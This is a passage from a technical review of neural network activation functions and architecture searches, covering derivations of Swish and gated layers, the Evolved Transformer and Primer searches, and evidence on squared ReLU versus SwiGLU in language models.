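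Balestriero and Baraniuk give two reasons why a soft choice, as in Swish, might train better than a hard one, as in ReLU. A hard choice ignores how close the input was to the boundary, and it stops the training signal from reaching the option not chosen. Both points are plausible, but their experiments tested a different idea, making the neurons' weight vectors orthogonal. A penalty encouraging this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.1% to 46.3%. Their best network reached 61.2%, but it combined exactly orthogonal weights with Swish, so it is unclear how much Swish contributed. They also suggested that soft versions of other curves could outperform Swish, but left this to future work. For the absolute value, their method gives u·tanh(u).

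Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Adaptive Activation Function*, arrived at a similar formula from another direction. They wanted an activation function that keeps the largest k percent of the values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If the values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this means keeping every x above μ + z·s, where z depends on k (1.96 for the top 2.5%). A sharp cutoff has no useful slope with respect to z, so training could not adjust it. The team therefore replaced the cutoff with a smooth step, which gives

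x·σ(ax + b)

where a sets the steepness of the step and b contains the threshold. With b = 0 this is Swish.

Lee and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as a theoretical explanation of why Swish won the search. The sigmoid enters only in the last step, as a convenient smooth substitute for the cutoff. The cumulative normal distribution would have worked equally well and led to GELU. The substitution is also accurate only for a steep step, and SiLU's is gentle. An input of 1 is well above the threshold, yet SiLU passes only 73% of it. Finally, setting b to zero removes the adaptive threshold, which was the purpose of the design. ASH, the function that keeps the threshold, improved results on image classification, detection, segmentation and generation in the team's experiments. The sampling idea therefore guided a new design, but ASH's success is weak evidence about Swish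 because Swish lacks the threshold.

Balestriero and Baraniuk's average is the same calculation that Elfwing and colleagues had made, with a different interpretation of the switch, so the agreement among these derivations is less impressive than it looks.

### The side below zero

The derivations also don't show whether the dip below zero helps. Two later designs address this question through the curve's slope, which controls the training signal, rather than its height.

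Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, choose the slope they want and integrate it to get the function. For negative inputs, their activation function, xIELU, has the slope

α(eˣ − 1) + ½

and training adjusts α. The slope is ½ at zero, as in SiLU and GELU. If α is greater than ½, the slope becomes negative further to the left, so the curve dips. With α = 1, for example, it reaches its lowest point of about −0.15 near x = −0.69. After that it behaves differently from SiLU, because it keeps rising as the input becomes more negative, where SiLU levels off at zero. The network can therefore learn how strongly negative inputs affect training, which hand-derived SiLU fixes in advance.

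*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes a method that keeps ReLU's output but trains the network with the derivative of a SiLU-like curve, (x + 1.67)·σ(x) − 0.835. A neuron with a mildly negative input then outputs exactly zero but still receives a training signal. If networks trained this way gain as much as SiLU networks do, the benefit of SiLU's negative side comes from its slope during training, and its small negative outputs are a by-product.

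### Gated neurons as pieces of a parabola

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, takes his title from Shazeer's closing remark and explains gated layers by what a neuron computes when its gate is open. Take a ReGLU neuron with a single number x as its input. Its gate reading is Gx + g, its linear reading is Ux + u, and its output weight is D. While the gate is open, the neuron contributes

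D(Gx + g)(Ux + u) = D[GU·x² + (Gu + gU)·x + gu]

This is a quadratic function of x. An ungated ReLU neuron contributes D(Gx + g), a straight line. A layer of ungated neurons therefore approximates a curve with joined straight segments, while a gated layer uses pieces of parabolas.

To see how much this helps, Queiruga constructs the weights by hand for a smooth target function on the interval from 0 to 1. He sets the gates so that one more neuron opens at each of n evenly spaced points, which divides the interval into cells of width h = 1/n. He then solves for the weights one cell at a time, from left to right. Each cell adds only one neuron, so he can choose its weights without changing the fit in earlier cells.

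In the ungated layer, the new neuron can only make the line meet the target at the end of the cell. The line doesn't follow the target's curvature between the ends, so the error is proportional to h² times the second derivative. In the gated layer, the new neuron can also match the target's curvature, so the leading error comes from the third derivative and is proportional to h³. The number of parameters P grows linearly with n (3n + 1 for the ungated layer, 5n + 1 for the gated one), so the error falls as P⁻² without a gate and as P⁻³ with one.

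Doubling the number of neurons therefore divides the error by four in the ungated layer and by eight in the gated layer. Going from 10 neurons to 40 divides the ungated layer's error by 16 and the gated layer's by 64.

Queiruga checked this by training networks of 1 to 50 neurons to reproduce the function 1/(1 + cos²(πx)). The error fell as P^−2.18 without a gate and as P^−3.12 with one, close to the calculated rates. He estimated that a gated layer with 15 neurons can match an ungated layer with 50. These results support the theory, though he tested it on the kind of problem for which he had derived it.

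He then tried problems with more inputs. The table gives the measured exponents, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster as the network grows.

| Problem | Inputs | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(4x)·sin(4y) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (synthetic) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Friedman 2 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| Friedman 3 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
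| Airfoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The gated layer improved faster on every problem except the house prices, where doubling either network reduced the error by only about 6%. Queiruga expects the exponents to shrink in proportion to the number of inputs, which would give −0.25 and −0.38 for eight inputs. Both measured exponents were far worse. House prices may not be a smooth function of the recorded variables, in which case there would be no curvature to match.

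The dependence on the number of inputs is a serious problem for applying the account to language models, whose feed-forward layers read hundreds or thousands of coordinates. With the 768 coordinates in Shazeer's models, the rule would give exponents of about −0.003 and −0.004, a difference too small to matter. Text presumably varies along far fewer than 768 directions, but nobody knows how many are relevant here.

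Shazeer's bilinear layer is a further difficulty for Queiruga's explanation. It has no activation function, so its neurons never switch on or off. With one input, such a layer computes a single parabola however many neurons it has, so widening it would soon stop helping. Yet it achieved nine tenths of ReGLU's improvement over ReLU in final log-perplexity. In a language model, then, most of the benefit seems to come from multiplying two linear functions of the input, with little added by dividing the function into many small pieces. This supports the x² in Queiruga's title but not his derivation of the rate. Stacking layers complicates the comparison, since products of products can form much more complicated functions than a parabola.

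Queiruga also used the argument to design a new layer, the Gated Quadratic Unit, which multiplies three readings instead of two. An open neuron is then cubic, so he hoped the error would fall as P⁻⁴. The measured exponent was about −3.5, better than the gated layer's but short of −4. He has tested the unit only on the one-dimensional problem of fitting a smooth curve, so it is unknown whether it helps elsewhere. He acknowledges that his effect may not dominate in large models. The same reasoning would favour squared ReLU, whose neurons are quadratic without a gate.

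### The condition-number account

Lyu and colleagues explain the gate in terms of how quickly a network trains. They use the neural tangent kernel, a square table with one row and one column for each training example. The entry for two examples is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed on each example. A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the output on the other.

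In a very wide network this table hardly changes during training, which makes training easy to analyse. The error splits into components, one for each eigenvector of the table. At every step, gradient descent multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The largest eigenvalue limits how high η can be before training becomes unstable, and the component with the smallest eigenvalue takes longest to disappear. The number of steps required therefore grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number.

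For a two-layer network with input vectors of d numbers, Lyu and colleagues derive the effect of adding a gate:

K̃ᵢⱼ ≈ Kᵢⱼ · (xᵢ·xⱼ / d)

Here K is the table without the gate and K̃ is the table with it. Under the assumption that every coordinate of every input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the factor in brackets is about 1 when i and j are the same example and close to 0 when they are different. The gate therefore preserves each example's influence on itself but removes most of its influence on the others, so the training steps interfere less.

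With n training examples of d coordinates each, where n > d + 1, the condition number grows as n/d for a ReLU network and as n/d² for ReGLU. Ignoring constants, a million examples with 100 coordinates each would give 10,000 for ReLU and 100 for ReGLU.

This calculation holds for wide two-layer networks whose internal features barely change and whose inputs have no structure. Real language models depart from all of these conditions, so Lyu and colleagues measured the condition number in a vision transformer and in GPT-2. They found that gated layers lowered it in both.

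Their theory also implies that the training curves of gated and ungated networks should cross. A ReLU network has a larger top eigenvalue than a ReGLU network, so at the same learning rate its error should fall faster at first. The ReGLU network has the larger smallest eigenvalue, so it should overtake later. The training curves of two-layer networks did cross in this way on both random data and MNIST, and the same happened with GELU against GeGLU and SiLU against SwiGLU. Raising the learning rate reduced the early lead of the ungated networks, as the team expected. Among the accounts of gating, this comes closest to a new prediction because it concerns the whole training curve and not just the final ranking.

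If gating mainly speeds up training, its benefit should shrink when both networks train for longer. In Shazeer's runs, ReGLU's lead over ReLU fell from 0.044 after 65,536 steps to 0.032 after 524,288. This fits that explanation, but a change of 0.012 between single long runs could be noise. If ReGLU was ever behind ReLU, it must have overtaken it before step 65,536.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether gated networks generalise better, meaning that their performance drops less between training data and new data. They compared networks at equal training loss, including versions of GPT-2 with SiLU and SwiGLU, and found no significant difference in this drop. Changing the optimiser affected it much more than adding a gate did. They therefore attribute the better results on new text to faster fitting of the training text. They do not use this explanation to propose a new layer. The extra factor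 in their formula does not depend on the activation function, so it is not a reason to prefer SiLU in the gate.

The two accounts of gating are compatible. Queiruga studies how well a layer could fit a function after nearly perfect training, and he trained his networks with Newton's method, which largely compensates for a bad condition number. Lyu and colleagues study how long ordinary gradient descent takes to reach that fit. A gated layer could have both advantages, but no experiment has yet compared how large they are in a language model.

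### Does the gate need to be unbounded?

SiLU grows without limit for positive inputs, and Queiruga's argument relies on this when he extends it from ReLU gates to SwiGLU, since a widely open SiLU gate behaves like the straight line x. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need it. They replaced SiLU in the gate with a function that rises, peaks and returns to zero:

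c·tanh(g)/cosh(g)

MemGLU takes the shape of its gate function from the equations of the memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The function is scaled by a constant c so that the average size of the gate's output matches SwiGLU's at the start of training. It peaks at c/2 when g ≈ 0.88 and falls to about 0.1c at g = 3, where SiLU equals 2.86.

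The team trained three pairs of language models at each of two sizes, 9 million and 30 million parameters. The two models in a pair had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order.

| Model size | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference | Pairs won by MemGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.11% | 3 of 3 |
| 30 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.12% | 0 of 3 |

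At these sizes the unbounded side is clearly not necessary. It is harder to judge whether it helps in larger models. The sign of the difference changed from the smaller size to the larger one in all three pairs, so SwiGLU could have an advantage that grows with model size. The smaller models were also poor at predicting text, with a loss equivalent to choosing among about 300 equally likely tokens.

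Models trained with SwiGLU come to depend on large gate values. Ge and colleagues altered only the positive side of the gate's activation curve in trained SwiGLU models. Capping it raised the loss by 0.03 in the 9-million-parameter models and by 0.12 in the larger ones. Removing it raised the loss by 0.40 and 0.96 respectively. In the larger SwiGLU models, 5% of gate values lay beyond the point where MemGLU peaks, but they produced 55% of the sum of the neurons' squared activations. In the MemGLU models, 4% of gate values lay beyond that point, and they produced 9% of the sum.

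Ge and colleagues conclude that training adapts to whatever gate shape is available. This fits their measurements and would also explain why so many gate functions perform almost equally well in other comparisons. They have not yet used it to make a new prediction. MemGLU is no improvement in practice, because in its current, unoptimised form it trained 10% more slowly than SwiGLU and used 19% more memory in the larger models.

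The result limits Queiruga's account without refuting it. A model can do without the quadratic growth at large gate readings. For small readings, though, MemGLU's curve is close to the straight line c·g, so its neurons are still approximately quadratic there, and they keep the multiplication that matters to Lyu and colleagues.

However, the experiment changed the negative side as well as the positive side. MemGLU's curve is symmetric about the origin, so a gate reading of −0.88 has as strong an effect as one of +0.88, whereas SiLU nearly closes the gate for negative readings. Gains on the negative side could therefore be making up for losses on the positive side. Shazeer's original sigmoid gate, which is also bounded, had a log-perplexity 0.027 higher than SwiGLU's, but that gate is half open at zero, so this comparison doesn't isolate the positive side either. A cleaner test would keep SiLU's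 negative half and flatten only the positive half from the start of training.

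## The Evolved Transformer and Primer: what the searches produced and what people kept

The 2017 search could change only a network's activation function. Google researchers then ran two searches that could rearrange most of the transformer block, producing the Evolved Transformer in 2019 and Primer in 2021. The main open-weight models today use neither architecture in full, but some use parts that the Primer search found.

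### Evolving a network for translation

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a better network for translating English into German. Like the original transformer, each candidate had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each half repeated a cell several times, and a cell had six blocks in the encoder or eight in the decoder. A block had two branches. Each branch took the output of an earlier block, optionally normalised it, and passed it through one layer and one activation function. The block then added, multiplied or concatenated the two results. There were eleven choices per block, plus the number of repeats for each cell, which made 156 choices and about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible networks.

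An appendix to *The Evolved Transformer* lists the layers the search could use, which included parts that people had already designed, such as attention with 4, 8 or 16 heads, several kinds of convolution and the gated linear unit. Swish, which the 2017 search had found, was one of three available activation functions. The search space also contained SwiGLU, because a block could multiply a branch that used Swish by a linear one. The search didn't return SwiGLU, which Shazeer tried by hand a year later, but it tested only about 15,000 candidates from a large space and could easily have missed it.

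The evolutionary search kept a population of 100 networks. It drew 30 at random, copied the best one, and gave each design choice in the copy a 2.5% chance of changing, or about four changes per copy. It then trained the new network, scored it by how well it predicted held-out translations, and used it to replace the worst network in another random draw of 30.

The researchers seeded the starting population with the original transformer, and this mattered more than anything else they tested about the method. In small trial searches, the best networks from a seeded start averaged a perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the original transformer (lower is better). When the same search started from random networks, the best results averaged 5.23, which was worse than the original transformer. After watching early runs, the researchers also added rules, such as requiring every candidate to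 have an unbroken residual path from input to output and, for most of the search, barring changes that removed normalisation.

Scoring candidates took the most compute. Training a transformer fully on this task took ten hours on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and the team could not find a task that needed less compute and predicted the full result well enough. They therefore set hurdles, scores that a candidate had to beat to keep training. In the main search, every candidate trained for 60,000 steps. After the first 5,000 candidates, the population's average score became the first hurdle, and later candidates that beat it trained for another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more, the team added a second hurdle, and candidates that also beat that one trained for a further 120,000. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never got past the first hurdle, and the search used 979 million training steps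 instead of 3.6 billion.

The hurdles improved the results only slightly. In the trial searches, stopping every candidate at 30,000 steps gave an average perplexity of 4.53 with the same amount of computation, though the results varied more between searches.

At the speed So and colleagues report, 979 million steps would take a single chip nearly four years. They spread the work over 270 chips. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for its own method. This method avoids training each candidate from scratch by using a weighted mixture of the options, as Strack and colleagues later did for activation functions. The network it found did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

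### The winning block

The team trained the top 20 candidates in full and named the best one the Evolved Transformer. One of its encoder cells replaces two ordinary transformer layers. In the first half of the cell, a gated linear unit replaces attention, and its output goes through two parallel layers, one of which is a convolution across three tokens. A convolution across nine tokens follows. The second half is almost identical to the layer it replaces. The decoder has a similar arrangement, with convolutions across seven and eleven tokens.

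So (2019) points out in the blog post *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* that the search encoded the two halves of the network separately, so the branched convolutions arose twice. He takes this as evidence that the design is strong. It is some evidence, but both halves come from a single winning network, and the same pattern appearing in separate searches would be more convincing.

The table compares the two designs on English to German translation. Each score is an average over 10 to 15 training runs.

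| Parameters, original / Evolved (millions) | BLEU, original | BLEU, Evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 / 7.2 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8 / 47.9 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1 / 64.1 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8 / 131.2 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210.4 / 221.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The Evolved Transformer outscored the original Transformer at every size, with 3 to 5% more parameters. The paper's claim of 37.6% fewer parameters comes from comparing its 131-million-parameter version with the original at 210 million, which scored slightly lower. However, the gain was smallest in the largest model, and language models were getting larger. After the team adjusted the depth, the best of three runs reached 29.8 BLEU, 0.1 points above the previous record.

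To find out why the Evolved Transformer was better, the researchers added each of its 16 differences to the original transformer and, separately, removed each one from the Evolved Transformer. No single change explained the 0.28 gap in perplexity. The largest effect came from simply making the decoder deeper, with four cells instead of three, which lowered the original's perplexity by 0.13. The fourth cell also pushed the original transformer over the search's parameter limit, so the search could include it only together with changes that reduced parameters elsewhere. Some of those changes probably made the network slightly worse, and replacing attention with the gated linear unit in the encoder looked like one of them. Changing one ReLU in the decoder to Swish improved perplexity by 0.02 to 0.04.

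A result like this is hard to reuse because the study did not isolate a small part of the cell that produced most of the benefit. Anyone who wanted the benefit had to copy the whole cell.

### Meena and the retest

Google used the whole Evolved Transformer cell in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on public social media conversations (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). Meena had one Evolved Transformer encoder block and 13 decoder blocks. The largest Evolved Transformer that fitted in memory reached a perplexity of 10.2, and the largest ordinary transformer reached 10.7 after the same number of steps. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity tended to get better ratings from human judges, so a difference of half a point could matter to users. However, the comparison was not independent, since So and Le co-wrote the Meena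 paper, and it held the number of training steps equal, not the training time.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* compared many transformer variants and reported less favourable results for the Evolved Transformer. After pre-training on web text, its loss was 0.025 higher than the standard transformer's. It scored about two points higher on SuperGLUE, but its summaries overlapped much less with human ones (10.8 against 17.8 on the ROUGE-2 measure). On English to German translation, the task used to evolve it, both designs scored 26.6 BLEU. The Evolved Transformer also completed 12% fewer training steps per second, even though each step needed fewer arithmetic operations.

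The retest was not entirely fair to the Evolved Transformer. The researchers kept all training settings fixed, although in 2019 the two designs had done best with different learning-rate schedules. Their standard transformer also had later improvements to the placement of normalisation and the encoding of positions. And they tested models of about 220 million parameters, a size at which the 2019 gain had been only 0.2 BLEU. Still, developers want a part that improves a model without retuning everything else, and on this evidence the Evolved Transformer did not do that. Most of the other modifications in the comparison failed too. The ones that helped mostly fell into three groups, none of which included the Evolved Transformer: small changes such as a new activation function, variants that used more parameters or computation, and inventions from the codebase the researchers used for the test.

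### Primer: a search over programs

The second search differed from the first in both its score and its search space. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave every candidate the same amount of training time, whereas the 2019 search had measured training in steps. By the new measure, a change that doubles the time per step but cuts the number of steps needed to a third is an improvement. Counting steps had hidden how slow the Evolved Transformer was. In the Primer team's tests on web text, it predicted text better than the original transformer after equal steps, but its slowness left it slightly behind after equal computation.

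In the new search space, a candidate was a short program for one decoder block, written in basic operations from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, instead of ready-made layers. Programs could use 39 operations, including addition, multiplication, squaring, sine, the maximum of a value and a constant, matrix multiplication and convolutions of several widths. Attention was not one of them, but a program could build it from matrix products, exponentials and a division. The original decoder block takes 37 lines when written this way.

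To make a new candidate, the search picked a parent and made one change to its program. It could insert or delete a line, swap two lines, or alter an input or a constant. These changes could produce almost any program, but most programs were useless. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Because of this, So and colleagues again started the search with copies of the transformer, and small test searches confirmed that random starts did not work.

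They also divided the starting program into subprograms that matched familiar concepts, such as self-attention, ReLU and layer normalisation. This didn't limit which programs the search could reach, but it made some changes much easier to reach. For example, one subprogram produced the queries, keys and values for every head, so adding a single line to it changed all of them.

The target of the Primer search was the lowest perplexity on LM1B, a set of English sentences, after 24 hours of training on one TPU, with models of about 35 million parameters. Training every candidate for 24 hours would have taken too much compute, so the researchers stopped at seven hours, by which time an ordinary transformer was close to its 24-hour result. They also set hurdles, and only the better half of the candidates continued past each one. This brought the average training time down to 1.1 hours per candidate.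 The team tried about 25,000 candidates and retrained the best 100 to choose the winner. The whole search took about 1,150 days of TPU time, somewhat less than the search for the Evolved Transformer.

### From raw output to two changes

Primer's program was 53 lines long and did not look designed. It multiplied the outputs of the attention projections by −1.12, applied a tanh after the softmax, and added attention's output to the residual stream twice. Several lines computed values that nothing else used. Evolution doesn't remove a harmless line unless something better happens to replace it. The constant −1.12 is harmless because training can adjust the neighbouring weight matrices to cancel it.

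To find out which differences mattered, So and colleagues added the main changes to an ordinary transformer one at a time, then removed them from Primer one at a time. They did both in two codebases, Tensor2Tensor (where the search had run) and T5. Testing in both directions is useful because a change may help only when combined with others. The second codebase guards against changes that work only because of some quirk of the first, the problem that had shown up in the 2021 retest.

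| Change in the raw program | What the tests showed | In Primer-EZ? |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring the output of ReLU | Helped in every test | Yes |
| Depthwise convolutions on queries, keys and values | Helped in every test | Yes |
| Feed-forward layer 12 times as wide as the residual stream, instead of 4 | Helped small models, less useful in larger ones | No |
| Normalisation after the feed-forward layer instead of before | Helped in some cases | No |
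| Altered formula for normalisation | Not always effective | No |
| Queries computed from the keys | Generally hurt | No |
| Learned scaling after the softmax | Helped, but only worked at a fixed text length | No |
| Multiplication by −1.12 and similar oddities | No meaningful effect | No |

Primer's altered normalisation looks new but is mathematically the same function as ordinary layer normalisation, which shows how misleading a search's raw output can be. Ordinary layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ from each number and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (x − μ)². Primer's program averages x(x − μ) instead. The two averages are equal because they differ by μ times the average of (x − μ), which is zero. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, both are ⅔. Any difference in a model's performance would therefore have to come from rounding or chance.

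The learned scaling failed because it applied learned numbers to the attention weights in a way that assumed every text had the same length. The search used a fixed length of 64 tokens, so its scoring did not penalise this limitation.

Primer-EZ is an ordinary transformer with squared ReLU and a convolution across three tokens after each query, key and value projection. These are the two Primer changes that helped everywhere and continued to help in larger models. Each inserts one operation that was already on the search's list, but finding where to put it was a real discovery in such an open search space. The Evolved Transformer's search space could not have expressed either change. Without Primer's other changes, Primer-EZ did about as well as the full Primer in most direct comparisons and slightly better in some.

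This last step is the main reason that Primer had more influence than the Evolved Transformer. The team's similar study in 2019 found 16 changes that mostly worked together, while Primer in 2021 gave developers two changes that need only a few lines of code each. The whole 53-line program scored best in the search, but the researchers picked out the part that was simple and seemed likely to last.

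### How much computation Primer saves

So and colleagues measured Primer's savings by how many times as much computation a baseline needs to reach the same perplexity. The paper's most quoted figure is 4.2 times, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. The stronger baseline, Transformer++, already had SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation.

| Model size | Baseline | Target | Computation needed by baseline, relative to Primer |
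|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Original transformer | Its final perplexity | 1.7 to 2.1 times |
| 110 million | Original transformer | Its final perplexity | 1.9 times |
| 537 million | Original T5 design | Its final perplexity (13.25) | 4.2 times |
| 537 million | Transformer++ | The same 13.25 | 1.2 times |
| 537 million | Transformer++ | Its own final perplexity (12.69) | 2 times |
| 1.9 billion | Transformer with GELU | Its final perplexity | 3 times |

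Most of the 4.2-fold saving comes from the weakness of the original T5 design, since Transformer++ reached the same quality with only about 20% more computation than Primer. At the harder target, Primer's saving over Transformer++ rises to a factor of two. The baseline improves very slowly near the end of a long run, so a competing model can match it in little time. The researchers acknowledge that people could have "gamed" such comparisons by training the baseline for longer than necessary, and they copied a published training schedule to avoid that suspicion. For a developer who already uses SwiGLU, the relevant savings are those over Transformer++, which are factors of about 1.2 and 2.

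The paper also states that Primer's savings grow with scale. This is true in two different senses. When model size is fixed, the ratio itself grows as training continues, for the reason just given. When each model has the best size for its budget, loss falls with computation c along a curve of the form

l = a·c^(−k)

and the curves for the different designs have nearly the same exponent k. Primer then needs a constant fraction of the baseline's computation at every level of quality. If that fraction is one half, it saves 50 hours on a 100-hour run and 500 hours on a 1,000-hour run. The amount saved grows, but the ratio doesn't. The team fitted these curves to models of 23 to 385 million parameters, which is far below the size of current models.

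The largest experiment compared models with 1.9 billion parameters, in a setup similar to that of one of the smaller GPT-3 models. Primer matched the baseline's perplexity with a third of the computation. The researchers also gave both models 27 language tasks with one worked example each. With a third of the computation, Primer did better on 5 tasks, worse on 1 and about the same on 21. With equal computation, it did better on 15 and worse on 2. The baseline used GELU without a gate, so this experiment doesn't show how much Primer would gain over a model with SwiGLU. In models with an encoder and a decoder, Primer-EZ did only as well as Transformer++.

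The team estimated that Primer saved about nine times as much computation in that one experiment as the search had used.

### An independent test, and what searches do now

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, who had no part in the original work, tested squared ReLU, which is half of Primer-EZ. They trained Llama-style models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, changed one component at a time, and averaged accuracy over twelve benchmarks. Replacing SwiGLU with squared ReLU, at the same number of parameters, raised the average from 48.3% to 48.8%. This gain was 2.4 times the standard deviation across three runs of the unchanged model, which was 0.2 points. It would be noteworthy in a single comparison, but it was not significant after they corrected for the 19 comparisons they made.

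At 3 billion parameters the gain was larger, 0.9 points. But they ran the unchanged model only once at this size, and all seven promising modifications they tried beat it, squared ReLU by the smallest margin, so an unlucky baseline run could explain the gain. The results suggest that squared ReLU does at least as well as SwiGLU at these sizes and may be slightly better. This agrees in direction with the Primer paper, which found squared ReLU ahead of the gated layers. The study doesn't confirm the savings claimed for Primer as a whole, because it measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training and did not include the convolutions. Only two of the 19 modifications passed the corrected test, and one of those failed to train at the larger size, so a tie with SwiGLU is a respectable result for a change found by a search on 35-million-parameter models.

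Later transformer searches were mostly designed to use less computation or to suit particular hardware. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes several that put all the options into one large network, and others that limit the search space to the choices that matter most. *Puzzle* (2024) applied this approach to released language models with tens of billions of parameters. It starts from a trained model, the parent, and trains alternative blocks to imitate the parent's blocks one at a time. It then uses mixed-integer programming, a standard method for choosing among fixed options under limits, to select the combination that best fits a given machine and workload. NVIDIA used this process to produce Nemotron-51B and Nemotron-49B, both optimised for a single H100 GPU. Since the process needs only a fraction of the parent's training computation, a company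 can repeat it for each kind of hardware. Puzzle is meant to make an existing model more efficient to run, whereas the Primer search looked for operations that would help language models in general.

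## Squared ReLU

Primer's search led to two recommended changes, and squaring the output of ReLU was the more effective of them. With input weights uᵢ and output weights oᵢ, a neuron then adds

max(uᵢ·x, 0)² oᵢ

to the residual stream. Doubling a positive input quadruples the output.

Krotov and Hopfield had already studied powers of ReLU in neural networks in 2016. Few people used these functions, and So and colleagues believed they were the first to show that one helps in transformers.

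### A ReGLU layer with one matrix fewer

A ReGLU neuron multiplies max(gᵢ·x, 0) by uᵢ·x. If the weight vectors gᵢ and uᵢ are the same, the product is the square of a ReLU. For example, if x = (1, 2) and gᵢ = uᵢ = (1, 1), both dot products are 3, so ReGLU gives 3 × 3 = 9 and squared ReLU gives 3² = 9. If x = (−1, −2), both dot products are −3, so the ReLU outputs 0 and both functions give 0.

If the weight vectors differ, a ReGLU neuron can also subtract its output vector, whereas a squared-ReLU neuron can only add.

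So and colleagues took the equivalence as a sign that squared ReLU captures the benefits of gated layers while being simpler. An open neuron is still quadratic in its input, the property Queiruga's account of gating relies on. But the equivalence also implies that a ReGLU layer can copy any squared-ReLU layer with the same number of neurons, so squared ReLU can't be more expressive at equal width. If squared ReLU does better at equal parameter count, the likely reasons are that it is easier to train or that it has 50% more neurons because it doesn't need the third matrix.

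### How it compares with SwiGLU

So and colleagues trained transformers with different activation functions on web text for 525,000 steps and found squared ReLU better than both ReGLU and SwiGLU. Shazeer, who had introduced SwiGLU a year earlier, was a co-author. Most of the results in their tables combine squared ReLU with Primer's convolutions, but they also tested it alone in a Synthesizer, a transformer whose substitute for attention needs less computation. There, replacing the original activation, which had no gate, with squared ReLU lowered perplexity from 19.57 to 18.83. The modified model matched the original's final quality with about half the computation.

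Later comparisons with SwiGLU found smaller differences. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the feed-forward function. Plain ReLU was behind throughout. Squared ReLU trailed the gated layers in the middle of training but caught up towards the end. At Meta, Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters and reported perplexities of 2.651 with squared ReLU and 2.654 with SwiGLU, though numbers this low are probably losses. Zhao and colleagues also found a near tie at 1.2 billion parameters.

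*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU inside the experts of small mixture-of-experts models, with three runs each. Squared ReLU lowered perplexity from 21.12 to 20.73 at 75 million parameters and from 19.40 to 18.97 at 152 million. ReGLU did slightly worse than SwiGLU at both sizes, so the advantage didn't come from replacing SiLU with ReLU. Ge attributes it to the trade-off between gating and width. Experts with both gated and ungated neurons did best, which suggests that gating contributes something that extra width doesn't replace.

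### Who uses it, and why most developers don't

NVIDIA is the main adopter of squared ReLU. It used the function in Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, then in Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3. Modded-NanoGPT, a public project in which people compete to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible, also uses it. The function suits that goal because Primer's search also selected for quality reached in a fixed training time.

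Most other developers chose SwiGLU, probably in large part because it came first. Shazeer published his table in 2020, and a retest he co-wrote had supported gated layers before the Primer paper appeared in 2021. PaLM and LLaMA then adopted SwiGLU. In their MemGLU paper, Ge and colleagues observe that modern models inherit SwiGLU's gate by default, and that wide adoption doesn't show that the gate's shape is necessary. Because quality was so similar, a developer who already had a working SwiGLU recipe had little reason to switch.

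Stability may be another reason. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-nano, a 124-million-parameter language model, with several activation functions. The largest activations in one early layer were about 42 with ReLU or GELU, but reached 178, 249 and 1,055 in three runs with squared ReLU. Squared ReLU still had a lower loss (3.233 to 3.251) than ReLU (3.290) or GELU (3.260). Capping the squared values at 50 removed the spikes and gave a loss of 3.236 in every run.

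Squaring the activation function lowered the ImageNet accuracy of MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, from 69.6% to 62.4% for ReLU and from 70.3% to 60.7% for GELU. A cap of 50 restored both to above 69%. Squared ReLU also failed completely in a small network without normalisation and in an image classifier with batch normalisation, where accuracy was 10% on a ten-class task. The search had scored candidates only on English text, so it could not detect such failures.

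*PowLU* links quadratic growth to unstable training. Squared ReLU grows quadratically for all positive inputs because it multiplies a number by itself, while SwiGLU does so only when its two linear projections of the input grow together.

### How many neurons are zero

Squared ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. Before training, about half the inputs are negative, so about half the neurons are off for any given token. The share of neurons that are off rises quickly once training begins. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that it rose from 50% to 82% in a Modded-NanoGPT model. They also measured the finished Nemotron-H-8B, where it hardly varied across 256 batches of text and never fell below 91.8%.

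| Model | Parameters | Zeros after squared ReLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
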